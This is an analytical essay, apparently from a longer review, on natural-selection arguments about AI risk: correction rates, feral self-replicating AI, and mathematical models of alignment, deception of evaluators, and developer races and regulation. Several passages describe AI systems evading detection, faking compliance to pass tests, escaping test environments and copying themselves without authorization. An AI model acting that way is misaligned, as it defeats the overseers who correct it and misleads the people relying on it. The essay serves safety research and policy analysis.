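In the earlier invented industry, autonomous agents' share fell when enough of their successors became less autonomous. The same kind of calculation shows how often developers must correct a harmful trait to keep it rare. Suppose again that agents with the trait grow by 20% a round and other agents by 5%. Each round, developers find and correct a fraction u of the harmful agents, which then join the others.

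The harmful group therefore multiplies by 1.20 × (1 − u) each round. If p is its share of the population, the population as a whole multiplies by 1.05 + 0.15p. The share stops changing when the two are equal:

1.20 × (1 − u) = 1.05 + 0.15p

p = 1 − 8u

With no correction, harmful agents eventually take over completely. If developers correct 5% of the harmful agents each round, their share settles at 60%. If developers correct 12.5% or more, the harmful agents die out, even though selection still favors them.

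So developers don't need to catch most harmful agents in any one round. They need to catch even fewer when those agents have a smaller advantage. If harmful agents grow by 6% instead of 20%, correcting just under 1% a round is enough. Dog breeders do far better than this because biting is easy to notice.

Correction depends on detecting the trait, though. Suppose developers inspect a quarter of all agents each round and recognize half of the harmful ones they inspect. They then correct 12.5% of harmful agents each round, and the trait disappears. If harmful behavior becomes harder to recognize and they spot only a fifth of the harmful agents they inspect, the correction rate falls to 5% and the harmful share rises toward 60%, even though they inspect as many agents as before. To bring it back to zero, they would need to inspect 62.5% of all agents every round.

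Correction can also favor the agents that are hardest to correct. Suppose two harmful kinds of agent, one obvious and one hidden, both grow by 20% a round. Developers correct 20% of the obvious kind each round but only 2% of the hidden kind. The obvious kind dies out, while the hidden kind's share of the population approaches 84%. If the hidden kind starts at one agent in a thousand and competes only with ordinary agents, it exceeds half the population after 63 rounds. Developers may believe they have solved the problem until the hidden kind becomes common.

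The calculation also supports Hendrycks's point about rivals. If careful developers correct 20% of harmful agents and careless developers correct none, the careless developers' harmful agents would keep increasing in number by 20% a round and would eventually dominate the market, even if the average correction rate looked sufficient at first. For the careful developers' work to matter, customers would have to prefer their agents, or someone would have to make the careless developers correct theirs.

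None of this shows that harmful agents spread faster, or that some variants evade detection and pass that trait on. If developers can improve a test whenever they discover what it missed, the detection rate could rise over time instead of falling.

### Feral AI

Both sides agree that feral AI, which copies itself and competes for resources entirely outside human control, would be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich accept that many generations of such competition would probably produce agents that seek dominance and resist being switched off. They quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined a walled robot factory in which millions of robots fight for control of the machinery and the winners build copies of themselves.

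AI systems can already do some of what blind selection would require. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they broke into computers to make unauthorized copies. A commenter on Boudry's essay says that an agent system running OpenAI models escaped from a sealed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Boudry's distinction still applies to these cases, because an escape is a single event and blind selection would need escaped copies to vary, pass on their differences and compete for many generations.

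It is hard to say how long that would take. When Müller, Steels and Szathmáry asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment", Boudry objected that the coronavirus came from a lineage that had undergone hundreds of millions of years of selection in wild animals. They replied that they had meant that people knew the possible routes to a pandemic beforehand and could have regulated them better. Boudry also measures time in years, but software generations can be short. At one generation a minute, a million generations take less than two years. That pace is conceivable for a prompt that an agent keeps rewriting, but not for a large model that takes weeks to train.

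Once feral AI existed, attempts to remove it could make it hardier, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry agrees, and expects some AI to go feral eventually, by accident or on purpose, but he doesn't expect it to end the world. Defenders have fought computer viruses for decades without a final victory or a catastrophe, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts.

But parasites sometimes wipe out their hosts. A skin fungus has probably driven dozens of amphibian species to extinction, helped by its ability to survive on other species. A parasite's need for its host usually limits the harm it does. Feral AI would need computers and electricity, but it would need people only as long as they were necessary to supply them. Past computer viruses are also a weak guide, because most could copy themselves but couldn't invent new ways to do so.

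Müller and colleagues respond to this uncertainty with the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry replies that caution can also do harm, as when Denmark and other countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine over blood clots, which COVID itself caused far more often. He is open to a narrower rule against catastrophes and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

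According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry go beyond a ban on release and recommend "absolute and complete" central human control over the reproduction of AI systems, because any gap would select for systems that can get through it. Boudry would rely more on docile AI to hunt down feral AI. Docile AI would have an advantage because it could run openly on as many computers as its owners could afford, while feral AI would have to steal or earn its processing time. But docile AI would also have to be about as capable as the AI it was hunting, and people would have to be sure that it was still docile.

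## Mathematical models of AI under selection

Hendrycks cited the Price equation but didn't model how competition would shape AI. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen pointed out that biology and economics have many evolutionary models. He asked why Hendrycks hadn't built one before publicly putting the chance of doom above 80%.

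Cowen wanted a model to include two simple ideas. The first is that people will, at least early on, copy and recommend the AIs that please them, as they did with GPT-4 over GPT-3.5. He doubted that most people want ruthless assistants. The second is that people can use principal-agent contracts, which tie a worker's pay to results when the employer can't watch the worker closely. In theory, these contracts work very well if the worker doesn't mind risk. A worker who dislikes risk will shirk more but still do a fair amount of work. If AIs shirked altogether, people might stop investing in them.

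### Serving people as insurance

The model by Lo and Zhao comes closest to Cowen's idea that people copy what pleases them. Each generation is a cycle of training and deployment that lasts about three months to a year. In each generation, a self-directed copy of an AI spends all its earnings on making more copies. An aligned copy spends a fraction c of its earnings on a service to people, such as maintaining infrastructure, and so leaves fewer copies. A lineage, such as a model family, consists of all the copies that have the same policy, and the policy determines the fraction f of them that are aligned.

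An AI lineage gains no advantage over others by being useful to people in general. If its service makes people richer and they buy more computers, every lineage gains, including those that contributed nothing. Alignment survives only if people favor the lineages that helped them.

When systems fail in the mathematical model, people can choose to restore the ones that served them. Copies of an AI model share weights, data centers and power supplies, so one fault can stop them all. OpenAI, for example, ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026.

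Suppose that the service costs 10% of earnings and that 5% of generations bring a failure. People restore every aligned copy and no self-directed one, and AIs can't restore themselves. In a normal generation, a self-directed copy leaves 1.5 copies and an aligned one leaves 1.35. In a failure, an aligned copy leaves one and a self-directed copy leaves none. Over twenty generations with one failure, which is the average number at this rate, lineages with different policies fare as follows:

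| Aligned share | Growth factor in a normal generation | Growth factor in a failure | Final size, starting from 1 |
|--|--|--|--|
| 0% | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 1.4625 | 0.25 | 343 |
| 50% | 1.425 | 0.5 | 418 |
| 100% | 1.35 | 1 | 299 |

The self-directed lineage has the highest expected growth in any single generation, but the first failure wipes it out. The fully aligned lineage survives failures best but grows too slowly in normal times. The half-aligned lineage does best overall, even though none of its copies cares about people or has decided to cooperate.

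Because growth multiplies from one generation to the next, the lineage that wins in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth. If p is the probability of a failure:

long-run growth = p × log(growth in a failure) + (1 − p) × log(growth in a normal generation)

When people help only after failures, the aligned share that maximizes this is:

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(a/h)/(2s − 1)

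People restore an aligned copy with probability s, the targeting accuracy, and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. The ratio a/h is AI's ability to restore itself divided by people's ability to restore it. The aligned share is zero if the formula gives a negative number, and it is capped at 100%.

The term p/c is the value of alignment as insurance, which is high when failures are common and service takes few resources. The middle term subtracts the effect of help given to copies that didn't earn it, and the last term subtracts the effect of AI's ability to manage without help. In the example, p/c is 50%. If people are 95% accurate in choosing which copies to help, and AI can restore itself a tenth as well as people can, misdirected help lowers the aligned share by about 5 percentage points and self-repair lowers it by about 11, leaving 34%.

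### When alignment stops paying

If people choose at random whom to help, with s at one half, alignment earns nothing and disappears. More generally, some alignment survives only if targeting is accurate enough:

s > [(1 − p)c(1 + a/h) + p] / [(1 − p)c + 2p]

The same condition, written as a limit on self-repair, is:

a/h < (2s − 1)p / [(1 − p)c] − (1 − s)

In the example, people need to be at least 79% accurate. If they are 95% accurate, alignment disappears once AI can restore itself 42% as well as they can. If failures occur in only 2% of generations, the required accuracy rises to 93% and the self-repair level at which alignment disappears falls to 13%. Making AI more reliable therefore weakens this particular reason for it to serve people.

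AI could pass the limit by investing in its own backups. If one unit of restoration is what people give each copy they restore, then at 95% accuracy each unit of earnings spent on serving people buys nine units of restoration. Once a unit of earnings spent on backups buys more than nine, selection abruptly shifts AI's spending from serving people to backups. AI could also pass the limit by becoming more numerous, if a fixed number of engineers has to divide their time among all the copies.

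Accurate targeting may not last either. Working out which systems really helped takes effort, but everyone benefits when AI becomes more helpful. Targeting is therefore a public good, like street lighting, and people are tempted to leave the cost to others. Lo and Zhao give people one of two inherited habits, careful targeting or indiscriminate help. Careful people gain ground only if:

private share of the benefit × total benefit of aligned AI > cost of targeting

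If everyone benefits equally, careful people receive no private share of the benefit and die out. Even with a private share, they need a critical mass. When too few people target carefully, no alignment survives, so the careful ones put themselves at a disadvantage and get nothing in return.

This is the least convincing part of the model, because learning and laws change people's habits much faster than evolution does. A government or an insurer could also pay specialists to do the checking for everyone. But free-riding doesn't depend on inheritance, as people also free-ride when they rely on product reviews and never write one.

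### When some alignment isn't enough

AI could keep serving people to some extent and still do them more harm than good. In the model, aligned activity raises the growth of the human population, self-directed activity lowers it, and both effects strengthen as AI becomes more numerous relative to people. If nothing limits these effects, people survive in the long run only if:

f* > harm / (benefit + harm)

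Here harm is the effect of a given amount of self-directed AI activity, and benefit is the effect of the same amount of aligned activity. If the two are equal, more than half of AI activity must be aligned, so the 34% in the example isn't enough. If the harm is half as large as the benefit, a third is needed and 34% is just enough. But if AI's capacity for self-repair then rises from 10% to 11% of people's, the aligned share falls to 33.1%, which is too low. In the model the human population then shrinks toward zero, provided AI can multiply without human help. If AI depends entirely on people to restore it, their decline weakens AI too, and the human population can't shrink to zero.

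Luck can also decide the outcome. In one set of simulations, a larger human population was better at restoring AI after failures, which encouraged alignment. All 1,000 runs had the same starting conditions and differed only in when failures happened. In 52% of them, people secured enough alignment within ten human generations. Lo and Zhao show one run that went well for people, which had five failures in the first human generation, and one that did not, which had one. The five failures held AI back long enough for the human population to grow.

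The gloomier results mostly assume that people help AI only after failures. The full model also allows rewards in normal times, such as extra funding, which is close to what Cowen had in mind. Full alignment wins, even without any failures, if:

(2s − 1) × reward ≥ c

At 95% accuracy and a 10% cost of service, a reward worth about 11% of a copy's normal output is enough. Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 combinations of values for the unknown quantities. Without rewards in normal times, the aligned share was large enough for human survival in 2.4% of the combinations. A 20% reward raised that figure to 36%. They warn that these percentages aren't probabilities, because they chose the ranges of values only for illustration.

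The model also assumes that copies in a lineage act independently, so some can be aligned while others aren't. This makes it more optimistic. But copies of one AI model may well behave alike, and if they all act together, a lineage can't hedge by mixing aligned and unaligned copies. Selection then favors either full alignment or none, and in the example with 34% alignment, it narrowly favors none.

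Selection in the model is also slow. In simulations where people enforced alignment for a while and then stopped, the aligned share took a median of 600 to 2,200 AI generations, depending on the case, to come close to its long-run level. Even at four generations a year, that is at least 150 years. The model may describe the direction of change correctly but be of little use for predicting the next decade, unless AI generations become much shorter.

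### Tests that reward appearances

People can also penalize systems that they judge to be self-directed, for example by denying them computing power. This works if the judgments are reliable, but otherwise people will sometimes penalize a system that really serves them and spare one designed to look good. Lo and Zhao find that overt self-direction remains profitable under a weak penalty, while a very harsh penalty can favor systems that only appear to comply. A penalty between these extremes may favor systems that really serve people, but no such penalty exists if evaluators make enough mistakes or faking is easy enough.

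Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulates a population of AI models. Each model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has a test score and a true value to the world. Models with better scores leave more successors. When scores were unrelated to true value, the share of beliefs that scored well but did harm rose from about 25% at the start to 35% by the end. When scores tracked true value perfectly, there were no such beliefs.

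Selecting more strongly on the test changed how fast the population settled but had little effect on where it ended up. In a more elaborate version, deception fell significantly only when Eicher combined better evaluators, tests that changed, and models that could mutate. The simulation represents beliefs as pairs of random numbers, so it can't show how common such a problem is in real models. It does suggest that selecting more strongly on a poor test can't replace improving the test.

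### AI that designs its successors

The Price equation has a well-known special case that biologists call Fisher's fundamental theorem, after Ronald Fisher, who published it in 1930. If the trait is fitness itself and every copy is exact, the equation becomes:

change in average fitness = variance of fitness / average fitness

A variance can't be negative, so average fitness never falls. In the hypothetical industry where half the agents grow by 20% a round and half by 5%, the average growth rate rises from 12.5% to 13% after one round.

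Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, asks what happens to this result when each AI designs the next. Because a successor may have little in common with its designer, Harris models possible programs as an endlessly branching tree that never leads back to an earlier program. People determine each program's fitness by deciding how much computing power its descendants get, but they don't decide what it designs.

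Average fitness can fall forever in this model, for example if every AI designs a single successor that is slightly worse than itself. A program's long-run success depends on what Harris calls its lineage exponent, the average rate at which its whole line of descendants multiplies. Suppose one program triples in the first round, but its descendants only replace themselves after that. Another program and all its descendants double every round. The first program's line leads 3 to 2 after one round but trails 3 to 1,024 after ten. Selection therefore favors programs that are good at designing successors, even if they multiply less themselves.

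Harris adds two conditions to ensure that fitness rises. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every AI must have at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which keeps copying itself unchanged. Locked copies preserve past successes, and the fittest of them outgrow everything else. Average fitness then approaches the highest value any program can reach.

This is good for people only if fitness measures what they want. Harris considers a case in which evaluators reward both useful abilities and successful deception of the evaluators:

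fitness = contribution from capability + contribution from deception

If capability can add up to 10 to fitness and deception up to 1, average fitness approaches 11, so the population ends up with as much of both as possible, even though deception contributes little. Harris suggests allocating computing power by automatic tests instead of human judgment. This would remove the reward for fooling people, but agents could still gain by exploiting flaws in the tests, as those in Vaid's experiments did.

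The result depends on the two contributions being additive. Harris assumes that capability and deception evolve independently and that evaluators never change how they allocate resources. If evaluators caught deceivers often enough and cut off their computing power, deception would lower fitness, and the same mathematics would predict selection against it. The model also leaves out communication between AIs and the merging of code from different lineages.

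High average fitness doesn't rule out disaster either if one bad program can do unlimited damage, because a few programs can fall short even when almost all are close to the maximum. The theorem also describes only the eventual outcome, not how many generations it would take to get there.

### Developers in a race

*To regulate or not* (2019), by Han, Pereira and colleagues, models how ways of working spread among AI developers. The AI itself plays no part in the model. Two developers compete for a large prize, such as dominance in some field of AI. A safe developer pays for precautions and works at speed 1. An unsafe one skips them and works at a higher speed v, but has a probability q of a disaster that wipes out its gains. Developers tend to imitate whoever earns more.

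Suppose the prize is close and worth much more than ordinary sales. Two safe developers split it. Two unsafe developers also split it and get it v times as fast, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − q. Both are therefore better off working safely if v(1 − q) is less than 1, or:

q > 1 − 1/v

But this doesn't mean that safety will spread. Against a safe rival, an unsafe developer takes the whole prize, and against an unsafe one it gets half. A safe developer gets half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. If the two kinds of rival are equally common, safety earns more only when 1/2 is greater than 3/2 × v(1 − q), or:

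q > 1 − 1/(3v)

In a race between two developers where skipping precautions makes work 50% faster, the two thresholds for the risk of disaster are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, rules that enforce safety only slow progress. Between the thresholds, the rules help, because developers would all earn more by working safely but competition pushes them to cut corners. Above 78%, developers choose safety anyway. With five developers, the upper threshold rises to 94%, because at least one is more likely to cut corners and win. If skipping precautions makes work only 10% faster, rules help in a two-developer race when the risk is between 9% and 70%.

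If the prize is so far off that ordinary sales matter more, speed matters much less and the chance of getting caught matters more. In an example using figures from Han and colleagues, the market is worth 4 a round, precautions cost 1, and inspectors catch an unsafe developer half the time. These inspections make safe development spread whatever the risk of disaster, even when that risk is below a third and developers would earn more by cutting corners. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators need to know how close the prize is before they act.

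However, the model measures social welfare by what developers earn. It leaves out customers and bystanders, and even in a version where disasters spread, they harm only other developers in the race. When the prize is close and cutting corners makes work 50% faster, safety is better overall once the risk of disaster exceeds 33%. If each disaster also harmed outsiders as much as the developer, that threshold would fall to 17%. A rule that slows progress in the model may therefore still be worth having.

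### Markets, control and missing measurements

The models differ in what spreads and in what people can do about it:

| Model | What spreads | What people control | What success depends on | Quantities nobody has measured |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Lo and Zhao | Aligned or self-directed behavior in AI lineages | Which systems they restore, reward or penalize | Earnings spent on copies, and recovery from failures | Rate of shared failures, accuracy of targeting, AI's capacity for self-repair |
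| Harris | Program designs | How much computing power each design gets | That allocation, and the quality of later designs | Chance of a locked copy, gain from deceiving evaluators |
| Han and colleagues | Safe or unsafe work among developers | Whether they monitor and punish unsafe work | Winning the prize and avoiding disaster | Speed gained by cutting corners, risk of disaster |

Unlike earlier models of competition between firms, none of these three models contains a market in which customers compare products and prices. The rewards in Lo and Zhao's model are a rough substitute. None of the three includes Cowen's contracts either, because no AI in them works harder when offered better terms.

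The models also differ in how much control people have. In Han and colleagues' model, developers make every decision. In Harris's model, people control computing power forever but have no influence over what AIs design, whereas developers today influence both, as in domestication. In Lo and Zhao's model, human control can weaken over time, which is the possibility that worries Hendrycks most.

The missing measurements matter because moderate changes in the unmeasured values can reverse the results. Lo and Zhao note that there is no record of the kind of shared failure their model depends on, so even its rough frequency is unknown. The risk of disaster in a race is also hard to estimate, because a reliable figure would require data from several disasters. The speed gained by cutting corners should be easier to measure, because a company could time similar projects with and without its safety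 reviews.

Researchers could also measure how much more buyers will pay for an AI that really serves people than for an equally capable one that only appears to. In Lo and Zhao's model, that premium can make full alignment win without any failures. An experiment would have to let buyers discover the difference as they would in ordinary use.

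## Whether the terms of competition can be changed

The sixth premise is that no participant or group of participants can change the terms of the competition. The other premises describe a pressure that favors autonomous AI agents. Predicting the outcome also requires the sixth, because people who could change the terms could remove that pressure and avoid its results.

The natural-selection argument combines three claims: that one firm can't by itself hold back from using autonomous AI agents, that firms can't agree to hold back together, and that governments can't change which practices are profitable. The first claim is plausible wherever customers can easily switch to a competitor, but the other two don't follow from it.

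### One firm, a group of firms and a government

Suppose that two rival firms each choose between careful and careless AI agents. A firm's yearly profit, in millions of dollars, depends on both choices:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|--|--|--|
| Firm is careful | 10 | 3 |
| Firm is careless | 12 | 6 |

A firm earns more by being careless whatever its rival does, so both are careless and each earns 6. Each would earn 10 if both were careful, but neither has a reason to be careful alone, so they have a reason to make an agreement. Whether it would last depends on whether each firm can see what the other is doing and punish a breach, which the table doesn't show.

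A government can make both firms careful without their agreement. If it fines careless firms 4 million, a careless firm earns 8 million if its rival is careful and 2 million if not, while a careful firm still earns 10 million or 3 million. Both firms then choose to be careful, and neither pays the fine. If inspectors catch only one careless firm in five, the fine has to be 20 million to have the same effect.

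With a fine of 2.5 million, each firm does better by being as careful or careless as its rival. The firms can therefore settle into both being careful or both being careless, depending on what each expects the other to do.

The table could also describe two countries, and no world government exists to fine them. This is the best reason to take the sixth premise seriously, especially for weapons. The lack of a world government is less of an obstacle for commercial products, because a country can set conditions for every company that sells there, including foreign companies whose own governments set none.

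### The case for inevitability

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, argue in *The future of AI is already written* that someone will inevitably build AI agents that fully replace human workers. They say their company can only choose whether to speed this up or wait for others to do it. They compare humanity to "a roaring stream flowing into a valley", which still reaches the valley floor when people put barriers in its way.

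Much of their evidence concerns inventions that several people made independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same process for making aluminum. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Civilizations also converged. When the Spanish reached the Aztecs after more than 10,000 years of separate development, both had irrigated farms, street grids, currency and tax collectors.

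Barnett and colleagues think a country that refused autonomous machines would quickly fall far behind economically, because such machines can do more work without needing more people. A vacuum cleaner helps a person clean a room faster, but the person still has to be there, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They think the same is true of almost every job.

They also discuss technologies that people seem to have stopped. They argue that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, gas and dams could replace it at similar cost. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop them. American restrictions on strong encryption collapsed in the 1990s as the software spread over the internet. They accept human cloning as an exception, but say it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive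 advantage.

These examples are evidence that inventions will arrive, but they are weaker evidence that people can't decide how to use them. Somebody would probably have invented the telephone around 1876 without Bell. But Britain put nearly all of its telephone service under the Post Office in 1912, while a private company, AT&T, dominated service in the United States. Nuclear weapons are also a weaker example than they look. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them within a decade or so, but today nine do, and none has used one in war since 1945.

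Barnett and colleagues concede that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible". That is most of what a critic of the sixth premise needs, because Hendrycks predicts the spread of a deceptive and loosely constrained kind of AI, not just of AI in general.

Their point about substitutes also counts against the premise. If a technology is easy to restrict when something else does nearly the same job at nearly the same cost, then an unconstrained agent should be easy to restrict where the same agent with a rule against lying could replace it. In the earlier purchasing-agent example, lying added only 2% to profit, so a ban on it would cost little. Banning autonomy would be harder wherever an agent that answers in seconds competes with people who take an hour, because nothing slower can replace it.

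Barnett and colleagues welcome full automation. They expect it to bring great wealth, medical cures that extend billions of lives, and perhaps an end to chronic pain, and they finish by inviting engineers to apply for jobs. But whether an outcome is good is a separate question from whether it is avoidable. The essay *water above the ocean* shares their technological determinism but treats it as grounds for alarm, for much the same reasons as *Gradual Disempowerment*. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, rejects the determinism and argues that people can speed up some technologies relative to others, which would mean that companies claiming to have no choice have in fact made one.

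### Assadi's three ways out

Guive Assadi of the Center for the Governance of AI considers a much longer period in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, which defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. A future with plenty of competition may not count as evolutionary, because people can choose competition, as when a society sets up competition between shops because it likes low prices.

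Farming is the main historical example. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from each acre, so there were more of them when the two groups fought over land. Over thousands of years hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. The writer Jared Diamond called the switch to farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake, because no one made the decision.

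Three things could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that are profitable but unwanted. Countries or other groups could coordinate well enough to ban them without a world government. Or defense could become so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its competitors. The people of the Andaman Islands, for example, kept their way of life for a long time partly because farmers had no ships that could reach them.

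The fishing community of Alanya in Turkey shows how coordination can work without a ruler. In the 1970s its fishers limited the number of licenses and divided the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for a starting place and moved over by one spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. The fishers enforced these rules themselves, presumably helped by the fact that a boat in the wrong place is easy to see. An instruction in an AI agent's prompt is harder to see. Agreements should therefore be easier to enforce among the few companies that train the largest models than among the millions of businesses that use them.

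Coordination has also worked between states. Assadi mentions the campaign against CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The 1987 Montreal Protocol restricted members' trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave countries a reason to join beyond goodwill.

Rivals can fail to make a deal even when both would gain from it. They may have different information about their strength and be unable to share it safely. For instance, a country that proves its missiles would survive an attack may reveal where they are. Rivals may also be unable to commit to keeping a deal. For example, two countries might agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and so give it 60% of the disputed land without a fight. The land makes that country stronger, and nothing stops it from asking for more the next year. One proposed remedy is for each side to deposit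 a large sum beforehand and lose the money if it breaks the agreement.

Assadi turns all this into a formula:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage)

Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed. Someone who put the three chances of failure at 80%, 60% and 70% must accept at least a 34% chance of an evolutionary future. To get the result below 1%, they would have to give each safeguard about a 79% chance of appearing. The formula leaves out the possibility that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first, which would lower the figure.

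The result is a minimum because a world government might exist and still choose badly. But it is a minimum only if competition always wins when all three safeguards are missing, which is close to the point in dispute. As a present-day counterexample, Assadi notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more than fossil fuels, which probably makes them poorer, yet their rivals haven't overwhelmed them.

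Such freedom may not last. People today have far more wealth than they need to survive, and technology changes too quickly for competition to weed out every habit that puts people at a disadvantage. If growth and invention eventually stop, there may be less room for choice. That is a reasonable worry about the distant future, but it gives little reason to doubt that a government can regulate AI agents in the next twenty years. Assadi observes that even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny part of the time left before the Earth can no longer support life, but a million years would be long enough for most purposes.

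A world government could also become a tyranny, which might never end because it would have no free neighbors to be compared with and no competitors to fall behind. This danger makes partial remedies more attractive, even though they would leave some competition in place.

### Aviation and nuclear power

Customer demand and regulation can change the terms of competition. Boudry and Friederich give aviation and nuclear power as examples of technologies that grew safer under competition. Airlines investigate accidents thoroughly and publish their safety records to win over passengers. Hendrycks accepts the aviation example and cites a 95% fall in American commercial aviation deaths over twenty years. Some analysts think the rules for nuclear reactors have become so strict that they hold back a useful source of energy.

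Boudry and Friederich's conclusion depends on strict regulation, liability law and customers who want safety. In nuclear power, the people living near a reactor often don't choose the electricity supplier, and American law has capped operators' liability for accidents since 1957, so much of the pressure to run plants safely had to come from regulators. Some also came from the operators themselves. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators together set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, because an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them.

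Competition can still make products less safe when regulators are lax. Boeing rushed to develop the 737 MAX to match a new Airbus, and it did not tell pilots about an automatic system that could push the nose down. The American regulator had left much of the checking to Boeing's employees. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators around the world grounded the model only after those deaths, costing Boeing billions of dollars.

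Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than nuclear technology, partly because it has so many uses. Engineers can list the ways a reactor might fail, such as a loss of coolant, and work backward to the causes. To stop the spread of nuclear weapons, inspectors can watch the few plants that enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium. AI could do harm by helping someone make a biological weapon, by concentrating political power, or in ways nobody has thought of. Advanced chips may be the nearest equivalent to enriched uranium, since very few factories can make them. But controls on chips mainly limit who can train large models, and do much less to limit how customers use them.

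The other reason is that AI agents are opaque, so developers learn less from accidents. Crash investigators can often work out exactly why a plane failed, and the manufacturer can then fix every plane of that type. An AI developer may have a complete record of what an agent did and still not know why it did it.

Boudry and Friederich argue that neither breadth nor opacity gives AI a reason to become selfish. They may be right, but their argument addresses Hendrycks's claim about selfishness, not the sixth premise. Breadth and opacity still make it harder for a regulator to recognize safe AI, which is necessary for rewarding it.

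### Expectations and opposition

People's responses to AI can change the terms of competition before any regulator acts. Jedlička, who criticized gradual scenarios in August 2026 for leaving out resistance, lists several social mechanisms that could redirect those scenarios. Political movements form and opponents organize against them. Countries adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules. Some people become attached to AI systems, while others push back because they feel someone is limiting their freedom.

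He emphasizes expectations. If customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails even if its finances were sound. The claim that nobody can slow AI down could make itself true in the same way. In the earlier example with a fine of 2.5 million, each firm is careful if it expects the other to be. If the managers of both firms have read that carelessness is inevitable, both will choose to be careless.

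Expectations about AI could also provoke opposition. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the approach of very advanced AI, possibly before such AI exists. People who expect to lose their jobs in five years may vote, strike or riot now.

This is a good reason to doubt that any scenario will run smoothly, but a weaker reason to expect safety, because several of the same mechanisms could help AI spread. Users who like a chatbot may fight a law that restricts it, and companies can move to the country with the loosest rules.

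### Hendrycks's remedies

Hendrycks forecasts only what happens if nobody intervenes, so he can propose remedies without contradicting himself. But those remedies might not survive the competition he describes.

Some proposals would change the AI itself. One is a "moral parliament", in which an AI simulates delegates for different moral theories and follows the outcome of their vote. Someone who thought utilitarianism 40% likely to be correct would give it 40% of the delegates. Another is an artificial conscience, a separate module that examines the actions an agent is considering and removes the immoral ones. Hendrycks also hopes that researchers will learn to inspect an AI's internal workings, perhaps with the help of other AIs.

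Hendrycks's fourth premise implies that a company that builds a conscience into its AI agents will lose to one that doesn't. He recognizes this problem, expects evolutionary pressure to work against any internal constraint, and concludes that such mechanisms are necessary but not sufficient. They can last only if something outside the company gives it a reason to keep them.

His most original proposal is the "AI Leviathan", a group of many AIs and people that would stop any AI that tried to dominate the rest. The name comes from Thomas Hobbes's term for a power strong enough to keep the peace. He borrows the idea from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that early human groups used weapons and alliances to restrain would-be tyrants.

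A Leviathan, a coalition that punishes cheating, would directly change which behavior is profitable. Suppose an agent gains $500 by cheating, the coalition catches one cheat in ten, and each agent it catches loses $10,000 worth of business because members stop trading with it. The average loss from cheating is then $1,000, more than the $500 gain. But if each member pays $100 a year for policing, a member that stops paying saves $100 and gets the same protection, so the coalition must also punish members that don't pay. Governments solve this problem by enforcing taxes, which they can do because they are stronger than any taxpayer.

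Hendrycks admits that the Leviathan, his proposed coalition of AIs, would fail if one AI became stronger than all the others combined, and that its members might conspire against people. To prevent such a conspiracy, he suggests making AIs depend on human wellbeing, but he expects AIs to eventually evolve ways around this. The Leviathan is therefore consistent with his argument only if it is temporary or if people keep deciding which AIs may join.

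Regulation and treaties fit his premises better because they act on companies and states, which people still run. He wants a regulator like the American one for aviation, which approves designs before aircraft fly. Aviation's rules were developed in response to accidents, but he wants AI regulation to come before them. He also advises against giving AIs rights for several decades, since rights would limit people's power to decide which systems spread.

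Regulators still have to measure the right thing, as Hendrycks's example of Volkswagen shows. The company installed software that made its diesel engines run cleaner when it detected an emissions test. The rules had made it profitable to pass the test, whether or not the cars were clean on the road. The fraud lasted for years, until independent researchers measured the exhaust during road driving. It then cost the company more than $30 billion.

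He ends by calling for cooperation that would "extinguish competitive pressures", which may go further than necessary. If a fine makes carelessness unprofitable, firms still compete, but the careful ones win the customers.

### Requests and promises in 2026

Several attempts to change how AI developers compete began in 2026. One way to judge each is by what a company would lose by ignoring it.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. A company would lose nothing by ignoring the statement. It had 1,134 signatures when it appeared on July 28 (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171, including those of the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic. The signers write that each company and country is under "intense competitive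 pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI progress. They agree with Hendrycks that one company can't hold back alone, but they don't agree that governments can do nothing about it.

The letter could still make a difference by changing expectations. John Schulman, one of the signers, wrote that it helps establish common knowledge, meaning that people at each company know that people elsewhere share their concern and know that others know it too. That knowledge could be enough to move both firms from carelessness to care in the example with a moderate fine, but it would not be enough in the example without one.

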